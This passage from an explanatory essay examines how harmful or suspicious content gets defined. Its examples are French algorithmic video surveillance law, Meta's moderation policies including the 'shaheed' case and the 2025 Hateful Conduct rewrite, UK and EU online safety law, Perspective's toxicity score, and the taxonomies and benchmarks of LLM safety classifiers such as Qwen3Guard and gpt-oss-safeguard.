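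But article 10 left the whole list of events to a government decree, which ministers could issue after hearing CNIL's opinion. More than sixty members of parliament challenged the bill before the Conseil constitutionnel, the court that reviews French statutes. According to the court's *Commentaire Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023), they argued that parliament had failed in its constitutional duty to fix the basic guarantees for civil liberties because it had not defined what the algorithms would detect. They also objected that the criteria did not rule out discrimination.

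The court rejected the challenge. It reasoned that Parliament had fixed the purpose and could leave the government to name the events that served it. The government, supervised by the courts, must make sure that each event presents or reveals a risk of terrorism or serious harm in the setting where it occurs. It must also choose events that software can detect without biometric data. According to the commentary, the court wanted to alert the government to the need to select the events precisely.

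This gives a judge a standard to apply, unlike the phrase "no apparent purpose" in Chicago's loitering ordinance. But it doesn't fully answer the members' objection. Ministers can add a ninth event by decree, without the public vote in Parliament that an Act requires, and a court can review the decree only if somebody brings a case.

The decree followed on 28 August 2023. Its eight events include neither "suspicious behaviour" nor loitering. Most describe a situation rather than a type of person, and someone who has fallen over is listed because they may need help. The wording still leaves much open to interpretation.

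| Event in the decree | What someone still has to settle |
|---|---|
| Abandoned object | How long it must stand alone, and how far from its owner |
| Presence or use of a weapon | Which objects count as weapons |
| Person or vehicle going against the common direction of travel | Which direction is the common one, and where |
| Person or vehicle entering or present in a forbidden or sensitive zone | Where the boundary runs, and what makes a zone "sensitive" |
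| Person on the ground after a fall | How to tell a fall from sitting or sleeping |
| Crowd movement | How many people, moving how suddenly |
| Excessive density of people | How many people per square metre |
| Outbreak of fire | Whether smoke alone is enough |

The list came from a national risk analysis that the Olympic intelligence centre prepared with 25 public and private bodies. According to the Comité d'évaluation, these included specialised state services, operators of vital infrastructure, transport companies and the organisers of the Games. They ranked each risk by its likelihood and consequences. The most serious risks included lone attackers with firearms, intrusions into restricted areas, and dense crowds that might surge after an incident. Abandoned bags ranked high partly because a bomb disposal team holds up the flow of spectators. The definition therefore has a documented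 rationale, which few commercial products can offer, but it reflects the priorities of people who run and secure large events. Passengers and spectators do not appear among the contributors.

The decree's closed list restricts what operators can do. It lets software report an abandoned bag but not search for its owner. The national railway, SNCF, and the Paris transport operator, RATP, had planned to test software in 2024 that would look for owners by clothing colour and general shape, under a European programme called Prevent. They cancelled the tests, partly because the 2023 Act did not provide for that kind of search.

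The people who set the system up decided much of what is in the right-hand column of the table. The state bought software from private companies, chiefly Wintics in the deployments the Comité d'évaluation examined. Engineers then calibrated it camera by camera under the supervision of an interior ministry official. The committee found that performance depended heavily on this calibration and that drawing a suitable detection zone was often difficult. Results also varied by type of event, and were among the better ones for intrusion and among the worst for falls. Although the system had a statute, a court ruling and a decree behind it, the person drawing the zone still decided where a "sensitive" area began.

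The committee noted that a French law of 2011 had replaced the word "videosurveillance" with "videoprotection" throughout the statute book, because the government wanted to stress that cameras protect people. The committee generally used the statutory terms, but it avoided calling cameras "intelligent" or "augmented" because it considered these words commentary rather than scientific or legal terms.

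### From Olympic venues to tourist sites

Parliament extended the trial beyond the Games, first to 2027, citing the 2030 Winter Olympics. In July 2026 the government proposed a further extension in a broad public order bill known as RIPOST. In the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026), it said that the purposes would stay strictly the same but the settings would become more varied, to include political events such as international summits and places such as tourist sites. Evaluators would learn more about the technology from more frequent use in more kinds of places.

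Parliament adopted the bill that month. The text published by the Sénat, the upper house, extends the trial to 31 December 2030. It adds buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious harm, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. The interior minister draws up the list. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld most of the law on 14 August 2026 but struck down several parts, RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reported. The extension remained in the law as article 50.

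La Quadrature du Net, which campaigns for digital rights, attacks the law in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026). It accuses the government of a "small steps" strategy in which each temporary trial prepares the way for a longer one. It also argues that the authorities interpret "risk of terrorism or serious harm" very broadly, since they have already used the system at Taylor Swift concerts, the NRJ Music Awards and Paris Saint-Germain football matches. In September 2026 the minister's list of places was still unknown.

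La Quadrature describes the software as a search for "suspicious" people, which fits the decree's eight events poorly. Its complaint about how long permits last is stronger and, if anything, understates the change. It reports that officials can issue permits for three months and renew them for as long as the threat persists. In the text parliament adopted, the three-month limit applies to exceptional circumstances. At a site with a permanent risk, a permit for the algorithms lasts as long as the permit for the cameras.

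RIPOST changed the setting but left the target category as it was, since the Act still refers to predetermined events and leaves a decree to specify them. In 2023, however, the court had tied the events to their setting, and the risk analysis behind the eight events concerned the Olympics. An unattended bag outside a stadium on the night of a final may well reveal a serious risk, but the same bag outside a museum on an ordinary weekday is more likely to be lost property. Whoever drafts the next decree would need another analysis to show that it belongs on the list.

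Britain has started from the technology instead of a list of events. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a legal framework for police use of facial recognition and similar tools. It included "inferential" technologies, which draw conclusions about a person's emotions or actions from images. This category covers both systems that detect that someone has collapsed and systems that infer hostile intent, although inferences about intent are far harder to check.

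### Suspicion as a product

In most places the closest equivalent to the French decree is a product manual. Axis publishes its definition of loitering, so a school that buys the software can at least read it and object. The school's pupils have no comparable opportunity unless the school gives them one.

Veesion sells French shops software that analyses customers' movements to detect shoplifting. A shopper reaching into their own bag is subject to a definition of suspicious behaviour that the company wrote and parliament has not approved. CNIL found that the software did not comply with data protection law, and in June 2024 a judge at the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, rejected the company's urgent application against that finding. La Quadrature du Net says that shops are still installing such systems on a large scale. Paul Midy, a member of parliament, tried to use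 the RIPOST bill to give the systems a legal basis, but a joint committee of the two houses dropped his amendment.

Some vendors also define suspicious behaviour by patterns over time. Flock, whose logs record American police searching footage by loitering labels, also sells tools that pick out vehicles by their movements over days or longer. The American Civil Liberties Union objected in 2025 that such tools generate suspicion, whereas police previously needed suspicion before they searched. Flock has promoted the tools as a way to fight crime that crosses state lines, and a car that repeatedly appears near burglaries in several states may be worth investigating. But each alert depends on a rule about how many trips a vehicle makes, between which places, and over how many days. A nurse who works nights in two towns can't tell whether her journeys would trigger an alert unless someone publishes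 the rule.

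## How platforms write rules on harmful content

Large social media platforms publish far more about their definitions than most camera vendors do. Anyone can read what Facebook counts as an attack on a religious group and see how the wording has changed. But the published text is only part of the definition, because the reviewers who decide whether individual posts break the rules work from longer internal guidance, and the platform trains its software on their decisions. The best documented example is Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

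### From complaint to classifier

Until about 2009, Facebook's reviewers had a single page listing things to delete, such as Hitler and naked people, without explaining why. They were mostly trained to remove whatever made them feel bad. That year Dave Willner, who worked on moderation, drafted about 15,000 words of rules. He and Jud Hoffman, the global policy manager, turned the draft into a manual that was more than 80 pages long by 2018. The public Community Standards came later and drew on the internal rules.

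A change to the rules often starts with outside pressure, such as a government request, press coverage, an advocacy group's campaign or a run of user complaints. According to Facebook's *Product Policy Forum Minutes* (2018), the policy team then gives colleagues a "heads up" that it plans to work on an issue. It collects opinions, analyses data and prepares options, and returns to the same forum with a recommendation. Those present include product managers, lawyers, communications staff and public policy leads, so the people who deal with governments and the press hear the proposal before it becomes a rule.

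According to Meta's *Policy Forum Minutes*, proposals reach the forum only after the company has consulted outsiders and reviewed research. These outsiders advise but don't vote. When they disagree, Meta looks for the views it finds most persuasive and does not try to reconcile them all. They are mostly experts and organisations, not a representative sample of users. To consult such a sample, a company would need another method, such as a survey or a public assembly.

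The process can be slow. According to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)*, which tracks the company's response to an outside opinion, the team began work in March 2023 on a policy for removing organisations from Meta's list of dangerous groups. The forum discussed the proposal that December, and Meta announced the new policy in January 2024.

Reviewers then apply the rule, which also makes them annotators. Meta says that they mark which policy a post violates and that it trains its classifiers on these decisions. It also deliberately sends them posts that the classifiers handle badly. Depending on the classifier's score and the thresholds Meta sets, the software leaves a post alone, queues it for a reviewer or removes it. If reviewers remove harmless posts because the guidance requires it, the classifier presumably learns to do the same.

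### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between standards and rules. A standard, such as "Remove hateful posts", states a value and leaves people to apply it, while a rule, such as "Remove posts that compare a religious group to insects", names facts they can check.

A standard works reasonably well when a few people with similar backgrounds apply it. In 2006 a team of ten at YouTube managed with one page of bullet points. Facebook's early reviewers were mostly recent American graduates, and so were many of its users. But by 2010 the company had users around the world and reviewers in Dublin and Hyderabad. Willner thought that even forty college students would disagree about what to remove if told to delete all racist speech. He compared his job to writing a technical manual, which can tell people to delete photos of orange hats but not photos of ugly clothes.

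Facebook trained its reviewers in India with a list of observable features that made a picture too sexual, followed by a general standard telling them to remove anything else that felt sexual or pornographic. Within a day or two, they were wrongly removing pictures of open-mouthed kissing. They had applied the standard sincerely, but their sense of what was sexual differed from that of the people who wrote it.

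Rules rely on proxies for what they are meant to prohibit, so they catch some acceptable content and miss some harmful content. A ban on orange hats that is meant to keep out ugly clothing, for example, excludes handsome orange hats and allows ugly green ones. Hoffman's team at Facebook counted a threat as credible if it specified at least three of four details: time, place, method and target. "I'm going to stab Lisa at the frat party" met this test because it gives a method, a target and a place. "I'm going to kill Anna tonight" did not, because it gives only a target and a time, although Anna may be in more danger than Lisa. Facebook also allowed attacks on institutions but not on groups of people, so "I hate Islam" could stay up while "I hate Muslims" could not, even if the same person meant the same thing by both.

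Bullying was harder still, because the usual definition includes a difference in power and a history between two people, and a reviewer can see neither. Hoffman's team instead settled on a rule that Facebook would remove a post if a private individual reported that it was about them and they didn't like it. Hoffman was sure that some people abused this rule to get harmless posts removed.

Hard cases also tend to add exceptions to a rule. In 2007 YouTube removed a violent video that turned out to show Egyptian police brutality, restored it as evidence of a human rights abuse, and wrote an exception to its ban on violence. As exceptions accumulate, a rule gets closer to what its writers meant but becomes harder for reviewers to apply and for users to predict.

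Meta's current policy, *Hateful Conduct*, lists protected characteristics, including race, religion, disability, sex, gender identity and serious disease. It also lists types of attack, such as comparisons to animals, slurs, and calls for exclusion. A reviewer checks whether a post makes one of these attacks on people because of a protected characteristic, and doesn't have to decide whether the post is hateful.

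Reviewers still need judgment to apply the details of Meta's policy. They have to recognise animals that are "culturally perceived as inferior". They also have to judge whether a sentence attacks at least half of a group, because the strictest part of the policy does not cover attacks on less than half. In April 2025 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions, considered a German post about immigrants and gang rape. Most members read it as a generalisation about immigrants and wanted it removed, but a minority thought it neither stated nor implied that all or most immigrants were rapists.

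### "Shaheed": when one word counted as praise

Until 2024, Meta used a single Arabic word, "shaheed", as a proxy for praise. It removed any post that used the word for a person in the most serious tier of its list of dangerous people and organisations. The list isn't public, but it is at least as extensive as the US government lists of terrorists and drug traffickers on which it draws. *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, a March 2024 advisory opinion from the Oversight Board, gives Meta's reasons. Meta took the word to mean "martyr", which is usually a compliment in English, so it treated the word as praise. It believed that praising people in that tier could contribute to violence, and it wanted a rule that reviewers and software could apply to huge numbers of posts.

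Meta knew that "shaheed" had more than one meaning. People also use it for those who die in accidents, in war or as victims of an attack, and it can be a first name. New Zealand's government used the plural, "shuhada", for the Muslims murdered in Christchurch in 2019. Meta normally let users report on, condemn or neutrally discuss anyone on its list of dangerous individuals, but it did not apply these exceptions to posts containing "shaheed". If a road's full name included "shaheed" and the name of a listed person, and a resident used it in a complaint about potholes, Meta would have removed the post and severely penalised the resident's account. Meta thought the word probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

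Meta began reviewing the rule in 2020. It consulted more than 40 people and organisations, including linguists, counterterrorism experts and digital rights groups, but could not settle on a replacement. In February 2023 it asked the Oversight Board to consider three options:

- Keep removing every such post.
- Allow the word only when a post fits an exception, such as news reporting, and contains no further praise or "signal of violence".
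- Allow the word unless the post contains further praise or a signal of violence.

Under the second option, a reviewer removes the post unless there is a good reason to leave it up, while under the third, the reviewer leaves it up unless there is a specific reason to remove it. Meta proposed six signals, including pictures of weapons, military language and references to real violence.

The Board received 101 public comments, of which 72 came from the United States and Canada and only 15 from the Middle East and North Africa. It partly made up for this imbalance by holding discussions focused on three regions where many people use the word "shaheed", and sessions on counterterrorism and automated moderation. Nobody produced research showing that calling a listed person "shaheed" causes violence, although a wish for martyrdom was linked to violent acts in individual cases.

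The Board was finishing its opinion when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and it delayed publication to check whether its advice still held. Researchers it hired looked at more than 12,000 public posts using the word and found two that supported Hamas. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers couldn't see posts that Meta had already removed. Meta, which could see them, reported no change in how people used the word.

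The Board recommended a version of the third option, under which Meta would remove a post that calls a listed person "shaheed" only if the post breaks another rule or contains one of three signals: a picture of a weapon, a statement about using or carrying one, or a reference to an attack on Meta's list of designated events. The Board said the exceptions for reporting, condemnation and neutral discussion should still apply to these posts, since news reports of a militant's death often show the militant armed. It rejected some of Meta's other signals, such as military language, as too broad. The proposal resembles the loitering laws that American state courts upheld, which required a specific element besides standing around.

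A minority of members disagreed. Some argued that terrorist groups use the word to glorify killers, and that this was dangerous enough to justify the ban. Others pointed out that nobody had good data on how much harm the word caused or how many posts Meta wrongly removed, and preferred to err on the side of safety. The majority gave more weight to the restriction on speech, which Meta admitted. Much of the disagreement was about what to do when evidence is missing, rather than what the word means.

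Meta tested the advice before accepting it. Its staff applied draft guidance to real posts from countries where the word was common, to see what would stay up with three signals instead of six. They concluded that three signals caught the most potentially harmful posts without restricting speech too much, and Meta agreed to adopt the new rule in July 2024. Many makers of detectors could run a similar test, though Meta's own staff decided which posts were harmful. Meta refused to publish the number of people and groups on its list, or the accuracy of its classifiers by language.

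The Board's data team later measured the effect. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* reports that the number of daily posts containing "shaheed" and seen more than 50,000 times rose by 19.5% after the change. This suggests that more people could use the word and reach an audience, but the figure includes posts about people who were never on the list, and events in the news could also have affected it. It also doesn't measure whether the additional posts did any harm. CyberWell's *Meta’s Oversight Board Loosens Policy Regulating Glorification of Violence* argues that the change lets prohibited content stay online, an objection that a count of popular posts can't settle.

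### Meta's 2025 rewrite

On 7 January 2025, Meta renamed its "Hate Speech" policy "Hateful Conduct", removed several types of attack from the list it prohibits, and added new exceptions.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate" or "I despise" a protected group | Listed as a banned expression of contempt | No longer listed |
| Saying that a protected group does not or should not exist | Banned | Ban deleted |
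| Calling women household objects or property | Banned | Ban deleted |
| Calling people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation | Banned as a statement of inferiority | Explicitly allowed |
| Calling for sex- or gender-based exclusion from sports | Allowed by unpublished guidance | Publicly allowed |
| Calling for sex- or gender-based exclusion from bathrooms | Allowed only after specialist staff reviewed the post | Publicly allowed, with no specialist review |

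Meta also deleted a sentence explaining that hate speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion" and may promote violence offline. It now justifies the policy by saying that people speak more freely when they don't feel attacked for who they are.

Meta changed much of its definition of hate in one announcement, which Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, made in a video. Grimes's *Meta updates allow users to call LGBT+ people mentally ill* quotes him as saying that recent elections felt like "a cultural tipping point towards once again prioritising speech". Meta would ordinarily have studied the effects through its policy forum and consulted the people affected, and it had earlier spent about four years on a single Arabic word. The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily, outside its regular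 procedure, and without saying publicly whether it had assessed their impact on human rights.

The first test of the new policy was the Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025), a decision on two American posts from 2024. In one, a woman filmed herself confronting a transgender woman in a university bathroom, and the caption called the transgender woman a "male student who thinks he's a girl". The other named a transgender girl who had won a school-age athletics race and called her a boy. Meta left both posts up, and a majority of the Board agreed. Meta and the majority also said that the outcome would have been the same under the old policy.

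A minority thought the posts had broken the old rules, including the ban on denying a protected group's existence. Meta reasoned that saying a particular woman is a man denies that she belongs to a group, but not that the group exists. The minority judged the posts by their aim, which it thought was to exclude transgender people by denying their identity. Although the old rule was detailed, its readers still disagreed about whether to follow its wording or its purpose.

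Meta also still uses a narrower form of Hoffman's solution to bullying. Its bullying policy bans misgendering a private adult only if that person reports the post. Nine people reported the bathroom video, but the woman in it did not, so Meta found no violation.

The Board also objected to the phrase "discourse about transgenderism" in the new policy, because "transgenderism" suggests that being transgender is an ideology. It told Meta to frame its rules neutrally and suggested "discourse about gender identity" instead. The published policy still contained "transgenderism" in late November 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Meta's Oversight Board Gives Hate a Pass* called the decision disastrous and repeated the LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD's remark that the Board had objected to an anti-trans word in the policy while allowing two anti-trans posts.

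The effect of the new wording is difficult to measure. Meta reduced its use of automated detection at the same time, so either change could explain a fall in removals. The number of violations can also fall because fewer posts now qualify as violations. The Board asked Meta to look for harm to LGBTQ people and other groups and to report every six months. In its *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2025), Meta initially answered that it was "assessing feasibility".

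### Categories written by legislators

Legislators set some categories too, and in Britain they nearly set one for lawful speech between adults. The Online Safety Bill of 2022 would have made the largest platforms assess the risk from content that was legal but harmful to adults, and state in their terms how they would treat it. Ministers were to list the main types, and a residual category covered anything else that posed a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of adults. Critics feared that platforms would remove lawful speech to be safe, and the government dropped the duty in November 2022. As a result, in 2026 a platform's own policy still largely determines whether an adult in Britain sees a cruel but lawful post, though the Act that Parliament passed in 2023 provides for the largest services to offer adults optional filters for some content, such as posts that encourage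 self-harm.

The Online Safety Act sets out three categories of content that is harmful to children. The first is pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and platforms that allow it must use effective age checks to keep children from seeing it. The second includes bullying, serious violence, incitement to hatred and dangerous stunts, and platforms must protect children in the age groups at risk of harm from it. The third is anything else that poses a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children, which is almost the same wording that the government had abandoned for adults. Ofcom, the regulator, has enforced these duties since July 2025, and its guidance partly defines the third category by naming content that promotes depression and content that shames people's bodies. Each platform still has to turn the Act and the guidance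 into instructions that a reviewer can use.

The European Union's Digital Services Act defines illegal content but not harmful content. Illegal content is anything that breaks EU law or the law of a member state, so whether a post is illegal can depend on the country. Displaying a swastika, for example, is generally a crime in Germany but not in every member state. The Act addresses lawful content through its rules on "systemic risk". Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess how their services could harm elections, public health, children or people's wellbeing, among other things, and reduce those risks. They can do so by changing what they recommend, without removing any particular post. This avoids a state definition of harmful speech, but platforms have to write their own labels for annotators, because systemic risk describes a whole service and can't be used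 to label a single post.

In January 2026, Ofcom and the European Commission used these two laws to investigate the social network X after its chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of real people. Ofcom asked, among other things, whether X had protected users from illegal images and kept children away from pornography. The Commission asked whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service.

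### How a comment filter defined "toxicity"

Some definitions spread because they are built into a free tool. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched Perspective in 2017 to help websites manage their comment sections. Perspective defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. Websites send it a comment and get back a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely a reader is to see the comment as toxic. According to a Jigsaw announcement republished by SalesTechStar, the service was handling 500 million requests a day.

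Perspective's definition suits its original purpose, since a newspaper wants readers to stay and talk, but it does not cover everything people mean by harmful speech. A courteous argument that one ethnic group should lose the vote may drive away fewer readers than a friendly exchange full of swearing. The tool's scores also depend on how annotators read different dialects.

Developers of language models then adopted Perspective for a different purpose. Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic used it to evaluate their models' output and to reduce harmful material in training data. A person alone with a chatbot isn't in a discussion that others might leave, so that part of Perspective's definition of toxicity no longer had an obvious meaning. Researchers could still use the score to compare models without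 writing a definition or paying annotators, but "toxicity" then meant whatever Perspective scored highly.

Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the final day of service, with no direct help for users who need to move elsewhere. Developers who want to keep tracking toxicity will have to choose another classifier. Its scores won't be comparable with Perspective's unless its makers and annotators meant the same thing by "toxicity" as Perspective's did.

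## How safety classifiers for language models define harm

Developers looking for a successor to Perspective can choose from many safety classifiers. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for these classifiers, covers 18 of them, from companies including Meta, NVIDIA and Alibaba. In one common design, the classifier's developer trains it to detect a fixed taxonomy of harms. In the other, whoever runs the classifier writes a policy and sends it to the model with each item.

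A classifier with a fixed taxonomy computes

y = f(x)

where x is the message and y is the label. A classifier that takes a policy computes

y = f(x, P)

where P = {r₁, …, rₙ} is the operator's list of rules. *SingGuard* (2026) sets up the task in this way, and allows the model to name only categories that appear in P. The operator can rewrite P at any time, but in both designs the developer trained f.

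### Definitions trained into the weights

Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service each have a fixed taxonomy of harms. Llama Guard 3 follows the hazard list of MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes the AILuminate safety benchmark.

Alibaba's Qwen Team describes how a taxonomy gets into the weights in its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The team wrote a policy with nine categories, divided them into finer topics and had language models write prompts on each. It paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of similar form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier wouldn't learn to object to the word "make". Several Qwen models then voted on the labels for unlabelled examples. On a set that people had labelled, the votes reached an F1 score above 0.9. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

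F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector with a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.80 has an F1 of 0.73. The team assembled more than 1.19 million examples.

In this design, the developer defines the categories. An operator can ignore a category or move a threshold, but changing what a category covers means collecting new labels and retraining the model. Developers also differ in what they want to detect. Qwen3Guard has a category for politically sensitive topics, which covers deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures. On the Qwen team's own Chinese-language test of such prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard model reached an F1 of 88.6% and Llama Guard 4 reached 18.9%. The gap probably reflects what each company set out to detect more than how well it trained its model.

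### One line in three taxonomies

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a speech about crime, and the draft contains the line "Ex-convicts are vermin." *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) reprints the definitions of hate that OpenAI and MLCommons use. The table shows how those definitions and Qwen3Guard's apply to the line.

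| Taxonomy | Treatment of hate | "Ex-convicts are vermin" |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | Covers hate against people for any of eight listed characteristics, among them race, religion, disability and caste. Attacks on any other group count as harassment. | Flag as harassment |
| MLCommons AILuminate | Covers demeaning people for sensitive personal characteristics. Demeaning them for their job, politics or criminal history is acceptable. | Allow |
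| Qwen3Guard | Has no separate category. Hate speech falls under "Unethical Acts", along with insults, stereotypes and offensive language. | Flag as an unethical act |

An operator who used OpenAI's service to block hate but not harassment would let the line through. The companies' lists of protected characteristics also differ slightly. Meta's list for Llama Guard 3 includes serious disease and OpenAI's does not, so an attack on people with tuberculosis is clearly hate under Meta's definition, while under OpenAI's it depends on whether tuberculosis counts as a disability.

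These answers come from reading the published definitions. A trained classifier may produce different answers, because it learned from labelled examples that may not match those definitions.

### The same sentences through seven systems

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, measured how much such systems differ by giving seven of them the same 1.3 million artificial sentences. The seven were the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, four general-purpose language models and Perspective. Each hateful sentence combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups, one of 55 hateful phrases and, in most cases, a call to act. Positive and neutral sentences served as controls. The researchers gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech, to see which definition each model would apply by default.

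The average score for the hateful sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. For hateful sentences about "woke people", OpenAI's service averaged 0.417 and Mistral's 0.943. The same hateful phrases averaged 0.822 across all seven systems when they attacked people for their sexual orientation and 0.557 when they attacked people for their education.

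These averages are an imperfect guide to how often the systems would make different decisions, because a score of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing in every system. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the results that OpenAI's service flags sentences scoring above about 0.40 and Mistral's flags those above about 0.63, so a score of 0.5 would count as hate for OpenAI but not for Mistral. Perspective scores toxicity rather than hate.

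The positive sentences are better evidence. Mistral's service gave sentences praising members of the Ku Klux Klan an average score above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03, and these scores fall on opposite sides of any plausible threshold. The pattern suggests that Mistral's service treats the mention of a hateful group as a sign of hate and that OpenAI's gives more weight to the sentiment of the sentence. Either choice is defensible, since praise for the Klan is itself harmful. The systems also disagreed on sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people". With slurs against Black people, average scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0.018 to 0.142 for OpenAI's service.

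Template sentences lack the context and coded language of real posts, and developers have since replaced several of these models. But *xList-Hate* (2026), whose review includes later research, also concludes that prompted language models share no single, stable notion of hate speech.

### A label for disputed cases

Benchmarks differ as much as classifiers do in what they count as harmful. The Qwen Team found that WildGuard, a classifier from the research institute Ai2, matched the labels of the Aegis benchmark well but was far too strict for OpenAI's moderation benchmark. A classifier that can only answer "safe" or "unsafe" will therefore do badly on one of the two.

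Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on which policy applies. To assign this label, the team split its training data in half. It trained a strict model and a lenient model on each half by changing the proportion of safe to unsafe examples, then used both to label the other half. It labelled an example "controversial" when the two models disagreed. The team later used a larger model to help correct errors in the labels.

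An operator can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The choice has a large effect on the F1 scores of the largest Qwen3Guard model for user prompts:

| Benchmark | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4% | 76.0% |
| OpenAI moderation | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| ToxicChat | 68.9% | 82.8% |

The team's headline average of 90.0% on English prompts uses the better-scoring mode for each benchmark. An operator with no labelled data wouldn't know which mode to pick, so they should expect a somewhat lower score.

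The "Controversial" label acknowledges that the line between safe and unsafe content is unsettled, and it lets operators decide cases that other developers decide for them. But the developer still chooses which cases those are. "Controversial" means that two Qwen models disagreed after training on different mixes of examples, and people may be divided over a message on which both models agree. There is some evidence that model uncertainty points to disputed cases. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people relabel prompts that a set of classifiers were uncertain about. The new labels matched the original dataset's for only 72% of these prompts, but the study did not relabel any easy prompts for comparison.

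### Policies supplied as text

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that anyone can download. The operator supplies a written policy and an item to classify, and the model writes out its reasoning before giving a label. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which OpenAI prepared with ROOST, an organisation that supports open safety tools, states that "your own taxonomy, definitions, and thresholds" will guide the result.

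CoPE, from the company Zentropi, is similar. ROOST's *Zentropi CoPE* explains that it has no predefined categories, so the operator has to write the policy. *CoPE* (2025) describes Contradictory Example Training, a method meant to teach the model to interpret a policy instead of memorising one. The name suggests that the model sees the same content with opposite labels under opposing policies, so that only the policy text can explain the difference. The current version, Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, is built on Google's Gemma 4 and accepts up to 256,000 tokens (words or parts of words). That is more than enough for Meta's content policy, which is 26,298 words long according to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026).

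Other developers have followed. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B* accepts the operator's own policy, and *Shieldstral* (2026) returns a score in response to the operator's question about the content. Alibaba trained a list of categories into *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), and operators can adjust them with a policy in the prompt.

The advantage is that a platform can change a rule quickly. If it decides to allow a word it used to ban, it can edit a sentence the same day, without commissioning new labels.

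### One sentence or 300 lines

Published taxonomies usually define each category of harm in a sentence or two. Berlin and Swanda argue that everyone who uses such a definition fills the gaps differently, and they propose replacing it with a "constitution", a long document for each category. They work for Cisco AI Defense, which sells safety filters, and Cisco is moving its whole safety taxonomy to this method, so the company has a commercial interest in the findings.

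The harassment constitution runs to more than 300 lines. Labellers should flag a conversation only if it involves a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour, such as a threat or a sustained campaign. The constitution also contains worked examples, past edge cases and rulings on neighbouring categories. Labellers give separate answers for intent (whether the user tried to cause harm) and content (whether harmful material appeared). A user who asks for a defamatory message about a colleague shows intent even if the chatbot refuses. A user who asks for a summary of a forum thread may receive abusive content without intending harm.

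Language models also help to write the constitution. Models from different companies label the same conversations. When they disagree, an AI agent traces the disagreement to a passage in the constitution and drafts a correction, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. Cisco describes the remaining human role as deciding what the category should mean, and gives that job to a subject-matter expert.

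Berlin and Swanda first compared people with models on 392 conversations from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that researchers use to test chatbots. Three people and three leading language models labelled each conversation for intent using the same constitution. The table gives the number of conversations per 1,000 on which the members of each group disagreed.

| Category | Three people | Three models |
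|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

They then compared definitions on WildChat, a collection of about a million real ChatGPT conversations. For each category they sampled 1,200 conversations and weighted the results to reflect how rare harmful content is. Six models labelled each conversation twice, once with a one-paragraph definition and once with the constitution. On harassing content, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on 47.2 conversations per 1,000 with the paragraph and 1.5 with the constitution. The paper's headline figure, a 57-fold reduction, is its best result. Disagreement between GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus about harassing intent fell from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000. The smallest gain was for hateful content, where disagreement between Gemini 3.1 and Opus fell from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000, well within the margin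 of error.

There is less evidence on flag rates. Berlin and Swanda state that small differences in definition can change how much a system flags by a factor of ten, but they give no table of flag rates. Their closest figures come from comparing labels for non-violent crime on the HarmBench conversations. Human annotators produced one set of labels, and GPT-5.4 produced six more, each from a different definition. Any two sets disagreed on between 209 and 587 conversations per 1,000. Majumdar and colleagues measured flag rates on posts from the social network Bluesky and found that adding detailed rules to the category names roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged.

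The gains in consistency are convincing, at least for the larger models and for categories as broad as harassment. It is less clear whether the labels are also better, because Berlin and Swanda mostly count a label as correct if it follows the constitution. Three of their four annotators did not flag the request "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?" The constitution lists piracy as a crime, so Berlin and Swanda treat this as a human error. But the dataset contained about 100 similar requests, and the three people were split on about 118 conversations in this category, so a single ruling on piracy may explain much of the gap between people and models. The annotators may have been careless, or they may have thought piracy didn't belong with drug dealing and fraud.

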